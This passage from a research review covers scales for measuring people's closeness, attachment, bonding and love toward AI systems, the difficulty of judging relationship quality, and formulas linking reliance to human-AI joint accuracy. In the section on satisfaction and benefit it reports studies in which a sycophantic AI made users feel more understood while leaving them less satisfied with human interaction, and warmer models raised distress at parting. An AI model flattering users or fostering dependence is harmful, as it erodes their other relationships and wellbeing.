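In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) later sorted the original 467 people into five groups by their circle scores, companionship scores, practical motives and belief that the AI has feelings. The averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

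| Group | Share of people | Overlap of circles | Belief that the AI has feelings | Closeness and care gained through the AI | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.00 | 1.13 | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.28 | 1.69 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.38 | 3.43 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 4.58 | 3.36 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
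| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 5.69 | 3.94 | 6.00 | 2.63 |

The groups accounted for 34% of the variation in closeness and care gained through the AI, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The 34% figure is less impressive because the researchers formed the groups partly from statements about closeness and care. Loneliness is a more independent test because it concerns a person's life in general. The group that felt closest to the AI was the least lonely, but it had only about 30 people.

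Sahandi and Banks conclude that deep companionship does not require people to see a mind in the AI, because even the closest group averaged just below the midpoint on belief in its feelings. Some members of that group must therefore have felt close without being convinced that the AI had feelings. But the group may also have included firm believers, and its average belief was still higher than any other group's.

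Researchers can supplement such ratings with a choice that takes some effort. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants rated their closeness to an AI assistant with the circles. At the end, they learned that the servers would shut down and could say goodbye to the AI or finish the study immediately. Saying goodbye may indicate attachment, though some people may do it out of politeness or curiosity.

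### Attachment anxiety and avoidance

Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between infants and their caregivers. Psychologists now also use it to describe adults by their attachment anxiety, which includes worry about being abandoned, and their attachment avoidance, or discomfort with closeness. Yang and Oshio (2025) applied both ideas to AI in *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*.

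The researchers first asked 56 people in China whether AI played the roles of an attachment figure. They counted 77% as using it as a "safe haven", meaning a source of comfort in distress, but either of two answers was enough to qualify. While 75% would count on AI for advice, only 20% would want to be with it when they felt upset. Asking a chatbot for advice is ordinary use, so it is poor evidence of attachment. The paper also reports that 75% used AI as a "secure base" from which to explore the world, but its counts for the two relevant questions allow at most 55%.

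The resulting Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale has seven items. Four measure anxiety, such as "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection", and three measure avoidance, such as "I prefer not to be too close to AI". In a further sample of 242 people, the two-factor model fitted very well (RMSEA 0.03, CFI 0.99). Internal consistency was 0.69 for anxiety and 0.79 for avoidance. Scores were moderately stable over a month, with a correlation of 0.69 among the 108 people who answered again.

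The evidence that these answers reflect attachment is weaker. People with more anxiety towards AI had somewhat lower self-esteem (−0.24) and slightly more anxiety about other people (0.17). The researchers had predicted that they would also use AI more often, but they did not. Avoidance of closeness with AI was unrelated to avoidance of closeness with people. Someone who prefers not to be too close to AI may be uncomfortable with intimacy, or may think that software is no substitute for a friend.

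The scale has no items about abandonment, because Yang and Oshio reasoned that an AI system cannot choose to leave. But the company that runs the system can change or withdraw it, and many users fear this.

### A bonding scale built from interviews

For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 people in China who had emotional relationships with AI. Thirty-five described the relationship as romantic, and 33 reported distress when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory. One participant logged in on a new phone, found that the AI no longer remembered their conversations, and compared the experience to losing a close friend.

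The researchers wrote statements based on the interviews and tested them on 673 Chinese users of conversational AI. Of these, 474 saw the AI as a confidant, friend, romantic partner or family member, and the rest saw it as a tool or assistant. In the final Human-AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI), people rate 20 statements from 1 to 5, with five statements for each of four dimensions.

| Dimension | Sample statement | Internal consistency | Correlation with AI-related flourishing |
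|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional realism | "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me" | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Separation anxiety | "I would feel heartbroken if the AI could not recognize me …" | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Emotional investment | "I often proactively share my daily life with the AI" | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Romantic intimacy | "I enjoy having intimate interactions with the AI" | 0.77 | 0.36 |

Internal consistency for the whole scale was 0.905. The researchers used half of the 474 bonded users to find the four factors and the other half to check them. In the second half, four factors fitted much better than one (CFI 0.92 against 0.83), but still missed the common threshold of 0.95. The scale also separated people who described their relationships with AI differently, as a valid scale should. Average scores were 2.2 among people who saw AI as a tool or assistant, 3.6 for a confidant, and 4.2 for a friend,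 partner or family member.

Agreement with any of the 20 statements indicates a stronger bond. The team removed every reverse-scored item because these items formed a separate factor, as negatively worded items may do in trust questionnaires. A person who tends to agree with statements regardless of their content will therefore get a high bonding score.

Among the bonded users, the total score correlated at 0.53 with flourishing and at 0.29 with the AI's perceived emotional ability. Chen and colleagues had reworded a standard flourishing questionnaire to be about the AI, with items such as "Interacting with this AI makes me feel more optimistic about the future". A person could agree with this and still be unhappy, so the first correlation shows that people with stronger bonds credited the AI with doing them more good, not that they were flourishing in general. Some of the correlation may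 also come from a tendency to agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content.

The researchers measured perceived emotional ability with four statements, including one about whether the AI adjusts to the user's emotions. Nearly everyone rated it highly, with an average of 4.30 out of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.40. So little variation tends to weaken any correlation, but the correlation of 0.29 with bond strength still suggests that bond strength reflects more than the user's opinion of the AI's emotional skill.

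The paper also reports averages of 5.83 for flourishing and 5.37 for attachment anxiety, which is an error because it describes both as five-point scales. If participants used seven-point scales, the error would not affect the correlations.

Chen and colleagues surveyed each person only once, and cross-sectional data cannot establish causation. A bond with an AI may make people feel better, or people may bond with an AI because it has already made them feel better. A third factor, such as an optimistic temperament, might produce both. People whose AI made them miserable may also have stopped using it and so never taken the survey. A single survey also cannot show whether a person's well-being rises or falls as the bond grows.

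*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longitudinal study of Character.AI users, found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being through less interaction with other people. This finding is compatible with the HAABI result, because people may get real comfort from an AI while losing more elsewhere. A positive correlation between bonding and AI-related flourishing is therefore not enough to show that bonding is beneficial. Longitudinal data do not establish cause either, since something else may lead people both to withdraw from others and to turn to AI. Randomly assigning people to chatbots with or without long-term memory, for example, would better test whether features that encourage bonding help or harm them.

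### Styles of love

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Love Toward AI*, based the Love Attitudes Scale toward AI on J. A. Lee's 1973 theory of six styles of love. People rate 24 items, four for each style, from 1 to 7. The researchers tested the scale on three Chinese samples totaling 899 people. The averages and correlations below come from the third sample, which had 205 people.

| Style | Sample item | Average | Correlation with trust in AI | Correlation with emotional dependence on AI |
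|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storge (friendship) | "I enjoy spending quiet time with my AI lover" | 5.78 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Pragma (practical) | "I highly value the problem-solving ability of my AI lover" | 5.44 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Eros (passionate) | "My AI lover's appearance perfectly matches my aesthetic" | 5.32 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Mania (possessive) | "I have a strong possessiveness towards my AI lover" | 4.79 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
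| Agape (selfless) | "For my AI lover, I am willing to endure anything" | 3.49 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Ludus (playful) | "A relationship with my AI lover does not require a long-term commitment" | 3.07 | −0.46 | −0.33 |

People endorsed friendship, practical and passionate love most, and playful love least. But only 341 of the 899 participants had had an AI lover. The rest imagined one, so the averages partly describe what people think such a relationship would be like. In the second sample, people who had had an AI lover scored higher on passionate, friendship and selfless love, while those who hadn't scored higher on playful and possessive love. The two groups did not differ significantly on practical love.

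The label "passionate" is also misleading. After pilot studies, the researchers removed emotion from the Eros items and kept only physical attraction. Eros scores correlated at 0.28 with a separate measure of passion, compared with 0.76 for friendship scores. The high Eros average therefore shows that people cared about an AI lover's looks and voice, but it is weak evidence that they sought passion.

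The six-factor model fitted the second sample well (RMSEA 0.05, CFI 0.96), though friendship love was hard to distinguish from the other styles. The friendship love factor explained 42% of the variation in its own items but shared 51% with another factor. Friendship love was the style most closely related to trust in AI. Possessive love, or wanting an AI to oneself, was related to emotional dependence but not significantly to trust.

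### The working alliance

In psychotherapy, the "working alliance" is the cooperative and emotional relationship between therapist and client, consisting of a bond and agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms* notes that researchers regard this alliance as a common factor in the outcomes of psychotherapy, and that several chatbot trials have measured it with the Working Alliance Inventory. The questionnaire's bond items cover topics such as mutual respect and feeling appreciated.

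In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) gave the 12-item short form to 1,205 users of Wysa, a mental health chatbot, who had symptoms of anxiety or depression. Within five days of installing the app, users averaged 3.64 out of 5 overall and 3.98 for the bond, which implies about 3.5 for goals and tasks. They therefore rated their bond with the chatbot higher than its help in working on the right things. The overall average rose over the next three days, but only 226 people answered again, and those who disliked the app were probably less likely to respond. Some of the researchers worked for the company behind Wysa.

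Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, compared bond scores from users of the chatbot Woebot with published scores for other forms of therapy, including face-to-face sessions. All the authors worked for Woebot's maker. Similar scores would not show that the bonds are alike, because people who chose the app may differ from therapy clients. Users may also mean something different when they say a program appreciates them than clients do when they say it of a therapist.

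Other studies have examined whether alliance scores are related to people's behaviour or outcomes. In the survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, people with higher scores used chatbots for mental health somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26). *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026) used data from a randomised trial of an app that reduced distress in adults with cancer. Such a trial can randomise who receives the app but not how strong an alliance they form, so if people with a stronger alliance improve more, it may be because feeling better makes them rate the app more highly.

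### The instruments compared

The table lists the main instruments and whether their designers, or the theory behind them, treat a high score as good.

| Instrument | What it measures | Items | People tested | Evidence of validity | Is a high score meant to be good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective pairs (Shang and colleagues) | Cognitive and emotional trust | 27 | 151 | Two factors, but correlated at 0.78 | Not in itself; trust may be unwarranted |
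| Overlapping circles | Closeness | 1 | 467, by Banks | Scores rise with companionship | Neutral |
| Machine companionship scale (Banks) | Companionship | 12 | 467 and 249 | Two factors in both samples; unexpected link with practical motives | Yes, since the definition requires a positive experience |
| Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (Yang and Oshio) | Attachment anxiety and avoidance | 7 | 242 | Good fit; weak correlations with related traits | No; both indicate insecurity in attachment theory |
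| HAABI (Chen and colleagues) | Strength of emotional bond | 20 | 673 | Separates users who see AI as a tool from those who see it as a friend or partner | Neutral |
| Love Attitudes Scale toward AI (Li and colleagues) | Six styles of love | 24 | 899 | Good fit; Eros only weakly related to passion | Neutral; it describes styles of love |
| Working Alliance Inventory, short form | Bond, goals and tasks | 12 | 1,205, by Beatty and colleagues | Established in psychotherapy; less clear for chatbots | Yes |

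Despite their different names, these instruments measure some of the same things. Sharing one's daily life with an AI counts as emotional investment in the HAABI and as friendship love in the Love Attitudes Scale. Care from the AI counts towards emotional realism in the HAABI and towards companionship in Banks's scale. If one study links "love" for AI to dependence and another links "bonding" to it, both may be reporting the same finding. Researchers can check by giving several scales to the same people. When Chen and colleagues did this, HAABI scores correlated at 0.54 with attachment anxiety, so a scale that describes bonds in neutral terms shares about 29% of its variance with a measure of insecure attachment.

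## Why relationship quality is hard to quantify

A person can feel close to an AI system that does them no good, so a closeness scale cannot by itself measure relationship quality. Researchers have not agreed on what else to measure. The usual methods for studying human relationships also work poorly when one party is software that a company can change suddenly.

### Satisfaction, closeness, benefit and independence

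A good relationship with an AI could mean at least four things. Satisfaction is how much the person enjoys it, and closeness is how strong the bond feels. Benefit is whether the person's life goes better, and independence is whether they can manage without the AI and keep up their other relationships. Experiments lasting several weeks show that these four don't always rise and fall together, so it matters which one researchers measure.

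*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* provides the clearest example, a trial that enrolled 2,028 UK adults, 89% of whom finished. Participants talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the internal activity of one model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and seemingly eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned participants to them.

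In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Sadness when conversations ended, the trial's measure of separation distress, was 6 points higher with the warmer versions, and this gap widened over the month. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). About 23% of participants came to like their AI less while finding it harder to part from.

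These health results compare warm AIs with cold ones, so they do not show whether a month with either was better than a month with no AI.

People can also be more satisfied with an AI but less satisfied with their interactions with other people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans spent three weeks discussing personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. People with the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it than people with the neutral AI did, and the difference grew during the study. But they rated their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with others. This difference is small, but measuring only how understood people felt by the AI would have missed it. In a separate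 experiment, 500 people tried all three styles and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, so users' preferences are a poor guide to what benefits them.

### Loneliness and dependence over weeks and months

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The analysis covered 981 people. The table lists differences between the assigned conditions separately from the correlation with how long people chose to use the chatbot.

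| Comparison | Loneliness (1 to 4) | Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned: neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Assigned: expressive voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Assigned: personal instead of open-ended conversation | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Not assigned: one standard deviation more daily use | +0.03 | +0.10 |

All these differences are small. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent, so whether the effect appears helpful or harmful depends on which outcome researchers measure.

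The last row does not show that heavy use causes loneliness or dependence. The analysis adjusted for people's scores at the start, but someone whose month went badly might both feel lonelier and chat more. The other rows are not pure effects of random assignment either, because the analysis held daily use constant. People given the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people given text. If longer use increases dependence, holding it constant makes the voice look better than it was.

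Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness over the month could have been seasonal. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also reported more in-person contact. Mood and general well-being did not differ significantly between the groups. Two weeks after the study ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

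Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from the AI. A questionnaire about their bond with ChatGPT would have missed this effect, because the AI seems to have changed their relationships with other people without being a companion itself. The sample probably under-represents the most attached users, since everyone in it had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week.

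Other trials suggest that the answer depends on the product and what it is compared with. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with 296 first-year students. Loneliness fell among those who texted another student every day, but a supportive chatbot did no better than a one-sentence diary. The chatbot did ease negative mood. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the paired students had briefly met in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. By contrast, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial in which loneliness fell faster among students given a well-being app than among those without it. Positive emotions also increased, but negative ones did not change.

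Results also depend on when loneliness is measured. In a week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people were less lonely just after talking to a chatbot than just before. Loneliness also declined over the week in the control group, so relief after each chat is not evidence of lasting improvement.

Over longer periods, researchers have only correlations, and these can depend on the questionnaire. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict disconnection.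 The single question may be more sensitive, or it may measure loneliness less accurately.

*Living with AI Companions*, the year-long survey of Character.AI users, found only a weak link between sustained companionship and lower well-being, with indirect associations of −0.02 to −0.03 in standardised units. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as final well-being, so unhappiness may have led people to see less of others.

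The long-term evidence on AI relationships is mixed, but it gives good reason to measure benefit and independence directly instead of inferring them from closeness.

### Only one party can answer

Researchers who study couples can ask both partners whether they feel cared for and compare the answers. A language model can answer this question too, but its answer is hard to interpret. In the trial with warm and cold versions, the researchers could make one model express more emotion, or claim more personal experience, by changing a single number. A model's statement that it cares about a user may reflect such a setting, its instructions or the human writing it learned from, and researchers can't tell from the statement alone whether it reflects anything more.

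One reply is that the AI's side does not matter. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that the user's perception is what gives the relationship its significance, and that whether the AI "feels" it too is largely irrelevant. They name three features that people may need to perceive in a close relationship:

- **Interdependence:** what each party does affects the other.
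- **Irreplaceability:** the relationship would lose its character with a different partner.
- **Continuity:** past interactions shape later ones.

Researchers can ask users about all three. For example, they could ask whether another chatbot would do just as well.

This reply works for defining a relationship, but it is weaker for judging how good one is. In the experiment with first-year students, the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, yet students were more likely to return a person's empathy. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can support someone else, though the experiment did not test this explanation separately. A few of the people Chen and colleagues interviewed had comforted their AI or felt guilty about neglecting it, so some users do feel that they give an AI something. Questionnaires could therefore ask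 about giving care as well as receiving it.

Users can also be wrong about what the AI does. Among people whose AI had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a warmer version rated it 13 points higher for personalisation. Researchers can check such impressions against conversation logs. They could also ask a friend or relative whether the user has become more withdrawn, which would partly make up for not having a second partner's account.

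### Updates and lost memories

If someone's closeness score falls from 5 to 4 over six months, the person may have changed, or the company may have replaced the model. In the Character.AI survey, the researchers could not separate these explanations because they did not know what the company had altered during the year. They had also changed one of their own questions, asking people to pick their main reason for using chatbots in the first survey and to rate several reasons in the second.

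In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases on 19 platforms in which a company altered or ended people's relationships with an AI, including OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. They measured signs of distress in Reddit posts before and after each change. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Several kinds of distress rose more when the change removed features that had sustained the relationship.

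Their method, an interrupted time series, projects the earlier trend forward and compares the projection with what happened. Suppose average closeness rises by 0.1 a month, from 4.0 in the first month to 4.5 in the sixth. After an update, it falls to 4.1 in the seventh month instead of the projected 4.6. The estimated effect is −0.5, whereas comparing only the first and last surveys would show a gain of 0.1.

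The method needs frequent measurements and a known date for the change. It can also mislead if something else happened at the same time, so Do and colleagues used other Reddit communities as controls. They included a change only if it cut off access completely or if users had visibly reacted badly. Because this selected cases in which distress was likely, their results do not describe ordinary updates.

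A stricter solution is to keep the system fixed. The four-week UK trial did this by using Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download and run unchanged. This made the trial less realistic, because the model was already well behind the best ones at the time and most people use products that keep changing.

### People who leave

People who dislike an AI tend to stop using it, so a survey of current users can make it look better than it is. Suppose 100 people start using a companion app. The 40 who stay gain 0.5 points of well-being on average, and the 60 who leave lose 0.5. A survey of the remaining users would show a gain of 0.5, but the average change across all 100 is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1.

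People who stop using a chatbot pose a different problem from people who drop out of the study. Of the 1,182 Character.AI users in the first survey, 439 answered the second, and 108 of these had stopped using chatbots. The researchers kept those 108 in the analysis and recorded their use as zero. This is better than dropping them, but a zero could mean that someone lost interest or that they quit because the chatbot was harming them.

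Most of the other 743 people had left the site where the researchers recruited them, which may have had nothing to do with AI. But heavier users and happier people were less likely to return. For each standard deviation of extra use at the start, the odds of returning were about 37% lower.

The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and then adjusts the results for it. The correction works best with a factor that affects whether people return but not how they feel. The number of tasks someone had completed on the recruitment site could be such a factor, since it strongly predicted their return. No correction can rule out that people left for reasons the first survey did not measure.

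Trials also lose participants. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people but analysed 39%. Their rules excluded anyone who missed three daily tasks in a row or sent too few messages, so the results describe people willing to keep talking to a chatbot. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 26% of the one-day group missed the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who stood to earn a much larger bonus. Unequal losses can create a difference between groups that were alike at the start.

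The best remedy is to keep paying people to answer after they stop using the system, and to analyse them in their assigned group. Randomly assigning people to stop, as Zhao and colleagues did, also lets researchers study quitting rather than lose data to it.

### How weights decide the ranking

Even perfect measurements would leave the question of how to combine them. Suppose two people have these scores from 1 to 7, where higher is better:

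| | Closeness | Benefit | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| User B | 3 | 5 | 4 |

An index multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Which user has the better relationship depends entirely on the weights.

| Weights (closeness, benefit, independence) | User A | User B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.0 | 4.0 | Tie |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.5 | 3.75 | User A |
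| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.2 | User B |

If benefit and independence have equal weights, User A has the higher overall score whenever closeness has more than a third of the total weight. More data cannot settle whether closeness should have that much weight, because choosing the weights is a judgement about what matters.

Equal weights are not neutral either. If closeness scores ranged from 1 to 7 while nearly everyone scored 3 or 4 for independence, a simple average would rank people mostly by closeness. Researchers can first rescale the scores to have the same spread, but that is also a choice about weights. An average also lets a high score make up for a low one, whereas minimum scores do not. If benefit and independence both had to be at least 4, User A's relationship would fail however close it was.

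### A profile or a single index

A profile reports each score separately. Its main advantage is that opposite changes stay visible. In the four-week UK trial, enjoyment of the warmer versions fell while distress at parting rose, and a single index that counted both as signs of a strong relationship could have stayed flat. A profile also lets readers apply their own priorities. A clinic might care most about benefit, and a parent about independence.

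Separate scores also help explain mixed results. Sahandi and Banks note that AI companions can relieve loneliness in isolated people, but that heavy and dependent use can make it worse. An average over all users could hide both effects.

The case for a single index is that people sometimes have to choose. A developer deciding which of two versions to release needs to rank them, and separate scores don't give a ranking when each version is better on two of them. Someone will then weigh the scores informally, perhaps in whichever way favours the version they already prefer, whereas an index at least makes the weights public.

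An index also limits selective reporting. If researchers test four independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Choosing one index in advance keeps that chance at 5%.

Researchers can combine some scores without combining all of them. The UK trial merged its questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being into one score for emotional health, and those on loneliness and social connection into another for social health, because the answers within each group were correlated. Closeness and independence can move in opposite directions, so there is much less reason to merge them. For research, a profile of separate scores is the better default. When a decision requires a single index, its designers should set the weights before seeing the results and report whether other reasonable weights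 would change the ranking.

### Psychological needs as a standard

Kirk and colleagues offer a standard for what the scores should measure. They call it socioaffective alignment, which means judging an AI system by how it affects its user's psychology and social life over time. They argue that developers usually treat a user's preferences as fixed and train a system to meet them, but a long relationship can change both what the user wants and how they judge what they get. A system could therefore earn high satisfaction ratings by making its user easier to please.

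They propose basic psychological needs as a steadier guide:

- **Competence:** the sense of mastering things. An AI that writes every difficult email for someone may please them today but leave them no better at it.
- **Autonomy:** making choices that are really one's own. This is at risk when an assistant that helps with decisions also shapes the preferences behind them.
- **Relatedness:** belonging and feeling connected. An AI may provide some of this while making human relationships seem too much trouble.

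Researchers can already measure these needs to some extent. Zhao and colleagues included a questionnaire about them, and people who had given up AI for two weeks later scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both competence and autonomy. But this difference appeared only in the follow-up two weeks after the study ended, which fewer people answered, so the finding needs to be replicated.

Autonomy is difficult to measure in practice, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, partly because it is hard to tell a legitimate change of mind from undue influence. A questionnaire does not solve this, because someone whose preferences an AI has reshaped may still feel entirely free.

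Relatedness has a different weakness, because if it includes feeling connected to the AI, a system that replaces a person's friends could score well. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic AI made people feel more understood by the AI but not by other people, and a combined score would have shown an improvement. Researchers would need to measure connection to the AI and connection to other people separately.

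Kirk and colleagues also do not assign weights in their proposal. They ask how to balance present against future well-being, and AI companionship against human contact, but do not answer. Two researchers could therefore accept all three needs and still disagree about User A and User B.

Critics could also call the standard paternalistic, because it allows an outsider to judge a relationship bad when the user is happy with it. Kirk and colleagues partly meet this objection by suggesting that systems help users notice patterns they would not endorse on reflection. Researchers could turn this into a measure by showing people a summary of how they have used an AI and asking whether they approve. But a year of using the AI may also have changed what they approve of. If people wrote down at the start what they wanted from the AI, researchers could see whether their goals had changed, but not whether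 the new goals were better.

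## Models of how reliance affects joint performance

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance describe how well a person settles disagreements with an AI system. A hospital, for example, also needs to know how often the final answers are right, and whether the doctor and the AI system do better together than either would alone. A simple formula connects the two reliance measures to this joint performance.

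### A formula for joint accuracy

Suppose each case has two possible answers, and the person keeps any answer that the AI agrees with. The final answer is then right if both were right from the start, if only the AI was right and the person switched, or if only the person was right and held firm:

joint accuracy = *b* + *a* × relative AI reliance + *h* × relative self-reliance

Here *b* is the share of cases where both are right, *a* the share where only the AI is right, and *h* the share where only the human is right. For the 100 scans, this gives

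0.60 + 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.77

The doctor alone was right on 70% of scans, and the program alone was right on 80%. The program's advice helped the doctor, but more patients would have received a correct finding from the program alone.

How often a person follows the AI is a poor guide to joint accuracy. This doctor followed the program in 17 of 30 disagreements, and accuracy could have ranged from 67% to 87% depending on which 17. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which people may also reject answers they had agreed with. Someone who follows two thirds of the recommendations of an AI that is right two thirds of the time could have an accuracy anywhere from 33% to 100%.

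When an AI is more accurate than a person, following it more often raises accuracy even if the person's judgement does not improve. If the doctor had followed the program in a randomly chosen share *f* of disagreements, expected accuracy would have been 0.70 + 0.10*f*. At the doctor's actual rate of 57%, expected accuracy would have been 75.7%, so the doctor's judgement added only 1.3 percentage points. Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, make the same point about "blindly" following an AI.

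### What it takes to beat the AI

The AI alone gets *b* + *a* of the cases right. The pair does better only if

*h* × relative self-reliance > *a* × (1 − relative AI reliance)

The left side is the share of cases where the person rightly overrides the AI, and the right side is the share where they wrongly override it. The doctor made 5 right overrides and 8 wrong ones, which explains the 3-point shortfall. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that when the AI is more accurate than the person and the person keeps the answers it agrees with, the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if right overrides outnumber wrong ones.

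The doctor could reach 81% either by accepting four more of the program's corrections, which would mean following it in 21 disagreements instead of 17, or by keeping four more of their own right answers, which would mean following it in only 13. Simply telling the doctor to trust the program more, or to trust it less, would not single out the cases where they should decide differently.

To do better than the program alone, the doctor has to settle more than 20 of the 30 disagreements correctly, because the program was right in 20 of them. This doctor settled 17 correctly. The required share rises quickly as the AI improves. The table is calculated for a doctor who is right 70% of the time alone and whose errors are independent of the AI's.

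| AI's accuracy | Only the AI is right | Only the doctor is right | Disagreements the doctor must settle correctly to beat the AI | Highest possible joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24% | 14% | more than 63% | 94% |
| 95% | 28.5% | 3.5% | more than 89% | 98.5% |
| 98% | 29.4% | 1.4% | more than 95% | 99.4% |

Real pairs usually have worse odds because people and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard, which leaves fewer errors that the person could correct. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the pair can outperform both the person and the AI working alone only within a certain range of AI ability, and that range narrows as their information overlaps more. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how the person's errors and the AI's must be related, and finds that current models do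 not naturally meet them on forecasting questions. Prompts designed to make a model's errors differ from people's had little effect.

### Overrides in seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi applied their conditions to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. Five of the studies used a simulated AI.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Overrode the AI (rightly / wrongly) | Switched to the AI's answer (rightly / wrongly) |
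|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

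Clinicians and the AI together were more accurate than either alone only in the three studies where unaided clinicians outperformed the AI. In the other four, clinicians were wrong more often than right when they overrode the AI.

Campagner and colleagues call those four results a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that the clinicians deferred too little. When the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right, clinicians in these four studies kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they switched only 16% to 41% of the time. They overrode the AI often, and most of their overrides were wrong because the AI was right in most disagreements.

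The X-ray study does not fit the formula, because clinicians changed 26 of the 191 answers that the AI had agreed with, 10 for the better and 16 for the worse. The pair still gained a lot, since right overrides outnumbered wrong ones by 36. But the study had only seven orthopedists and 12 images, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

### Separating how much people rely from when they rely

Joint accuracy can be low because someone follows the AI too often, too seldom, or in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these problems by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. The table applies the paper's definitions to the 100 scans, assuming that the available information reveals every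 AI error.

| Quantity | Definition | Doctor example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Better of always using the AI's answer and always using the person's | 80 |
| Rational benchmark | Ideal decision-maker's score | 90 |
| Appropriate reliance level | Share of disagreements in which the ideal decision-maker follows the AI | 20 ÷ 30 = 67% |
| Observed reliance level | Share in which the person follows it | 17 ÷ 30 = 57% |
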